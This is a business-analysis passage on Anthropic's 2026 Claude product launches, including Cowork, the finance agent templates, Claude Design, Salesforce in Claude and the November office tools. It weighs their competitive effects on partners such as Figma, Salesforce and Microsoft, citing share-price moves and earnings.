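The general release of Cowork in April made it easier for companies to connect Claude to other suppliers' programs. Administrators could choose which teams had access, and could now also let Claude read data through a connector without letting it change anything. On the same day, Zoom released a connector that gave Claude access to Zoom meeting summaries, transcripts and recordings.

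The announcement also contained a hint of competition with business-intelligence tools such as Microsoft's Power BI and Salesforce's Tableau. Anthropic quoted Nick Benyo, a software engineer at one of its customers, who said that staff were taking minutes to build dashboards that had previously required such a tool or an engineer's help, though he did not say that his company had cancelled any of these tools.

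On 7 July, Anthropic brought Cowork to the web and to phones. Until then, users had to keep the program open on a running computer (Dotson, 2026, *Anthropic brings Cowork out of the desktop and onto web and mobile*). Claude could now prepare a client briefing at six on a Monday morning while the user's laptop was off, and the user could answer its questions from a phone. Max subscribers got the new version first, as a beta.

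Automation services such as Zapier already ran scheduled tasks across programs. Zapier was also a Cowork customer and had used it to look for bottlenecks in its engineering work.

Anthropic also gave Cowork its own browser, which opens and uses websites without the tabs and logins in the user's ordinary browser (*Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser*). This made Claude a little less dependent on partners, because it could use websites even if nobody had built a connector for them and their owners had no arrangement with Anthropic.

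Anthropic merged Claude Cowork with its chat service for Pro and Max subscribers in September (*Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*) and for large companies on 23 October. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026), if a task requires code or files, Claude now continues working in a cloud environment run by Anthropic and returns the finished document.

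The merged product was most like other general assistants, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and did not copy any particular partner's product. But anyone who opened Claude to ask a quick question now had the agent in the same window, which brought Cowork closer to the "front door for work" that Scott White had described in February.

### The finance templates of May

Anthropic released ten agent templates for finance on 5 May, according to Noqta's *Anthropic Ships 10 Claude Finance Agents Targeting Wall Street's Back Office* (2026). They are easy to confuse with the ten plugins of 24 February. The February plugins each served a department or profession, and only five were for finance. All ten May templates are for finance, and each handles a narrower job. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* divides them into two groups:

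- Research and client work: writing pitchbooks (presentations for possible clients), preparing for meetings, reviewing company earnings, building financial models and following markets.
- Finance and operations: reviewing valuations, reconciling accounts, closing the books each month, checking financial statements and screening new clients, a legal duty of banks known as KYC ("know your customer").

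A firm can install a template as a plugin in Cowork or Claude Code, where an analyst works alongside it. The firm can also run the same template autonomously on Anthropic's developer platform, for example every night or across a set of deals. The platform logs each action so that compliance staff can inspect it. An agent that reconciles accounts overnight needs the accounting data, but no employee has to open the accounting program, so the firm might pay for fewer seats.

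The templates rely heavily on other companies for data. Anthropic added eight connectors, including ones to Dun & Bradstreet's business records and to Guidepoint's and Third Bridge's interviews with industry experts. Moody's built an app that opens inside Claude, with its credit ratings and data on more than 600 million companies. FactSet said its clients increasingly wanted to use AI directly on FactSet's data.

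Companies that sell software for carrying out procedures, rather than data, had less reason to be pleased. BlackLine, for example, sells software that helps accountants close their books. One of Anthropic's templates, available on any paid plan, runs the closing checklist, prepares journal entries and produces the reports. BlackLine's customers would still need evidence that Claude was reliable enough for their accounts, and the spreadsheet tests later in the year gave them reason to be careful.

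In May, Anthropic was more clearly a supplier to Microsoft. Its add-ins for Excel, PowerPoint and Word were now generally available, and one for Outlook was to follow. Users still worked in Microsoft's programs and paid for them. Claude could now produce slides that updated when the underlying numbers changed, which would fix the mismatch between spreadsheet and slide in the Alder example.

### Claude Design and Figma's shares

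Claude Design, launched on 17 April, competed more directly with existing software. It makes slides, marketing material and prototypes of apps and websites. A user describes what they need, Claude builds a first version, and the user improves it by commenting, editing the text or moving sliders for things like spacing and colour. Claude can also read a company's code and design files to learn its usual colours, fonts and components.

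Figma sells a program in which designers do much of this work together. Adobe and Canva also sell design software. Anthropic included Claude Design in its paid plans, within their usage limits, and gave it its own editing screen. Users could send their designs to Canva or save them as PowerPoint, PDF or web files, but the launch announcement did not mention an export to Figma. According to *How the product designer who built Claude Design uses it* (Parrott, 2026), Claude Design was a research preview in April and a beta by July.

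DesignRush reported that Anthropic executive Mike Krieger resigned from Figma's board three days before the launch. The timing suggests that someone saw a conflict between his two roles.

Figma's shares closed down 6.9% and Adobe's 1.5% on the day Anthropic launched Claude Design, according to TechCentral.ie's *Figma and Adobe shares fall after Anthropic releases design tool* (2026). Reuters' *BUZZ-Figma slides after Anthropic unveils Claude Design* (2026) reported that Figma had been up as much as 5.6% that day before falling to $19.03, about 11% below its high. The reversal suggests that the launch caused much of the fall.

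The launch can explain only a small part of the fall in Figma's share price that year. At $19.03, the shares were down 49.1% since January, from about $37.40. Only about $1.30 of that roughly $18.40 drop came on the day of the launch. Investors had been selling Figma for months before then, although some may have expected a product like this one.

Figma missed most of the recovery in software shares. Just before its November results, its shares traded at about $20.90, less than 3% above their price before the launch. The iShares software fund had gained 41% between April and mid-October.

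### Salesforce in Claude

Salesforce helped Anthropic put Claude between Salesforce and its users. In March, Salesforce had released Headless 360, a set of tools that let agents use its data and workflows without opening its program. Customers connected these tools to several AI products, most often Claude, according to *Salesforce just put its entire CRM inside Claude* (Nuñez, 2026). But the connection was too technical for most salespeople to set up.

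Patrick Stokes, who runs Salesforce's applications and marketing, said Anthropic's staff already used Salesforce almost entirely through Claude. On 26 August, the two companies announced Salesforce in Claude, a plugin based on that arrangement. The open beta began on 15 September, according to Anthropic's *Salesforce in Claude*. An administrator connects the plugin once for the whole company.

The plugin has 37 skills for jobs such as researching an account or preparing for a call. When a seller asks Claude to update a deal, Claude looks for a skill that covers the task and follows its instructions. It sends the change to Salesforce after the seller approves it. Salesforce's server applies the seller's existing permissions, so Claude cannot open records that the seller can't.

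Stokes argued that Salesforce's value lay in its data and the business rules customers had built over years, not in its screens. A seller who used to click through dozens of records to plan a morning could now ask Claude instead, and Stokes thought sellers would use Salesforce more because it took less effort. Salesforce's *Claudeforce* (2026) calls this a shift from "software as the interface to software powering every interface".

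Nuñez noted that Salesforce had an interest in this view because it charges for the extra use. Each edition of its software includes a certain amount of access for agents, and higher editions offer more. Customers pay Anthropic separately for Claude. If a customer's salespeople did most of their work in Claude, the customer could compare the two bills and ask how many ordinary Salesforce seats it still needed.

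### The office tools of November

On 10 November, eight days before it priced its shares, Anthropic announced products for everyday office work. Simons (2026), in *Claude now has its own workplace tools*, described them as a challenge to Microsoft Office and Google Workspace.

| Product | What it does | Similar products | Status in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sheets | Spreadsheets that Claude and a team edit together | Excel, Google Sheets, Airtable | Beta |
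| Claude Whiteboards | A shared board for planning and brainstorming | Miro, Lucid | Beta |
| Claude Data | Dashboards and narrated videos based on company data | Tableau, Power BI | Generally available |
| Claude Meetings | Takes notes, answers questions and drafts documents during video calls | Otter, Granola, Fireflies.ai | Beta from 12 November |

Anthropic said in *Claude Whiteboards, Claude Sheets, and Claude Data* (2026) that Sheets had "simple spreadsheet functionality" for now, and that people who needed more could export their work or use Claude inside Excel. They could also keep using partners' programs, such as Airtable and Smartsheet for spreadsheets or Miro for whiteboards.

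But the same announcement said that documents, boards, sheets and dashboards could now "stay in Claude". Before then, users often had to move Claude's work to another program, where Claude could no longer follow the changes. White's answer in February had been to connect Claude to those programs, and in November Anthropic also offered its own.

Claude Data depends more on other companies because it draws on data that customers keep in systems such as Snowflake, Google's BigQuery and Salesforce. It also competes with Tableau, which Salesforce owns. A customer's data team can certify the queries that everyone at the company should use.

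#### Claude on video calls

The beta of Meetings began on 12 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Meetings, now in beta* (2026). Some reports put the release two days too early. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic launches new suits of AI office productivity tools*, described Meetings as already in beta on 10 November, but Anthropic said that day in *Working with Claude Sheets, Whiteboards, and Interactive Connectors* (2026) that it was "coming soon".

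Claude joins a call as a visible participant. If a team planning an event asks how much last year's one cost, Claude can ask for permission to look it up, then post the figure in the meeting chat. It can also write the plan while people discuss it. Afterwards it saves the notes and a transcript, but not the audio, on a page that invited colleagues can edit. By default it stays out of calls with people from other organisations.

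At first Meetings worked only with Google Meet, so Anthropic still relied on Google for the calls. Anthropic competed with companies that sell notes and transcripts. Team and Enterprise customers paid nothing extra for Meetings, according to *Anthropic launches Claude Meetings for live video calls* (Sugue, 2026). A company that pays $15 a month for each of 200 employees to use a separate note-taking service could save $36,000 a year by cancelling it, if Claude's notes are good enough.

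Otter, Granola, Fireflies.ai and Gong, which sell tools for recording or analysing conversations, were nonetheless Anthropic's partners in the launch. Anthropic was working with them so that customers could soon send Claude's transcripts to the partners' programs. This could suit Gong, which analyses sales calls, better than a company whose customers mainly want notes. In April, Cowork had depended on Zoom for meeting summaries, but seven months later Claude could write them itself.

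#### Partners' programs inside Claude

Anthropic also introduced interactive connectors that day, which open a partner's program beside the conversation or full screen. Claude can work in the program while the user watches. *Claude arbeitet jetzt direkt in Asana und Canva* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists Asana, Canva, Dropbox and monday.com among the first partners. The document program Notion opens with its full editor, and users sign in with their own Notion account.

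These partners keep their customers' data and subscriptions, and people still see their programs, but inside a window that Anthropic controls. Smaller companies might accept this in exchange for new users, since even people on Claude's free plan can use the connectors.

Forlini reported that more than 9,000 apps were available through connectors. Anthropic's figure of more than 9,000 includes both plugins and connectors, and some come from individual users, so the number of companies taking part must be smaller.

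Microsoft's shares fell more than 2% after the announcement, a drop within the range of normal daily trading and far smaller than the falls in February.

Two weeks later, on 24 November, Anthropic began letting users in a beta test open custom tools made by Claude as ordinary Mac or Windows apps, according to its *Turn artifacts into Mac and Windows apps* (2026). Claude could already build these tools, such as a table for reviewing contracts or a tracker for customer accounts. A team that wants a simple tracker might now build one instead of paying for seats in a larger product.

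### Salesforce and Figma compared

Both companies work with Anthropic. Salesforce built a plugin with it, and Figma was building its own interactive connection to Claude in November. The four tests nevertheless give different results:

| Test | Salesforce | Figma |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Salesforce keeps the records and permissions | Figma keeps its own files; projects made in Claude Design stay with Anthropic unless the user exports them |
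| Billing | Salesforce and Anthropic each send a bill | Figma bills for its program; a Claude plan covers Claude Design |
| Screen | Claude, for sellers who use the plugin | Claude, for people who use Claude Design |
| Sales | Growing, with no separate figures for the plugin | Above forecasts in the third quarter |

For data and billing, Anthropic is mainly a supplier to Salesforce. Salesforce has given up some control of the user interface to Anthropic, as well as to ChatGPT and Copilot. Because Salesforce connects to all three, customers can change assistants and keep the same records. This gives Salesforce some protection if Anthropic becomes more of a rival.

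It is too early to judge from Salesforce's sales. The plugin had been in open beta for less than seven weeks when the quarter ended in October, so it could have had little effect on the 8.5% growth excluding Informatica. Better evidence would be a comparison of what Salesforce earns from agents' use of its data with the number of seats the same customers renew.

Anthropic competes with Figma on the first three tests, at least for work that a customer does entirely in Claude Design. Yet Figma was still selling well. It took in $391.42 million in the third quarter and raised its forecast, according to *Figma (NYSE:FIG) Releases Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.32 EPS* (Williams, 2026). At its higher-spending customers, the number of people using its AI credits each week had grown by nearly 50%, according to *Figma Expands AI Credits at Current Prices* (EconoTimes, 2026).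 Customers spend these credits on Figma's own AI features, so many customers evidently wanted AI inside the program they already had.

Figma's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading following the results and were down about 10% the next afternoon, at $18.73, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Figma Drops 10% After Filing Q3 2026 Results With the SEC* (2026). Jadeja (2026) reported in *FIG Stock Could Surprise Wall Street as Figma Pushes Deeper Into AI* that the shares were still falling towards their lowest price in a year in late November. Investors may have feared competition that had not yet affected Figma's results. They may also have worried about profit margins, because AI features cost money each time someone uses them. Figma had begun to use its own model for more of this work, doubling the model's share of it.

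Figma's sales may also be a poor measure of Claude Design's success. Anthropic built the product partly for founders, product managers and marketers with no design training. Many of them would never have paid for Figma, so Claude Design could gain many users without Figma losing customers.
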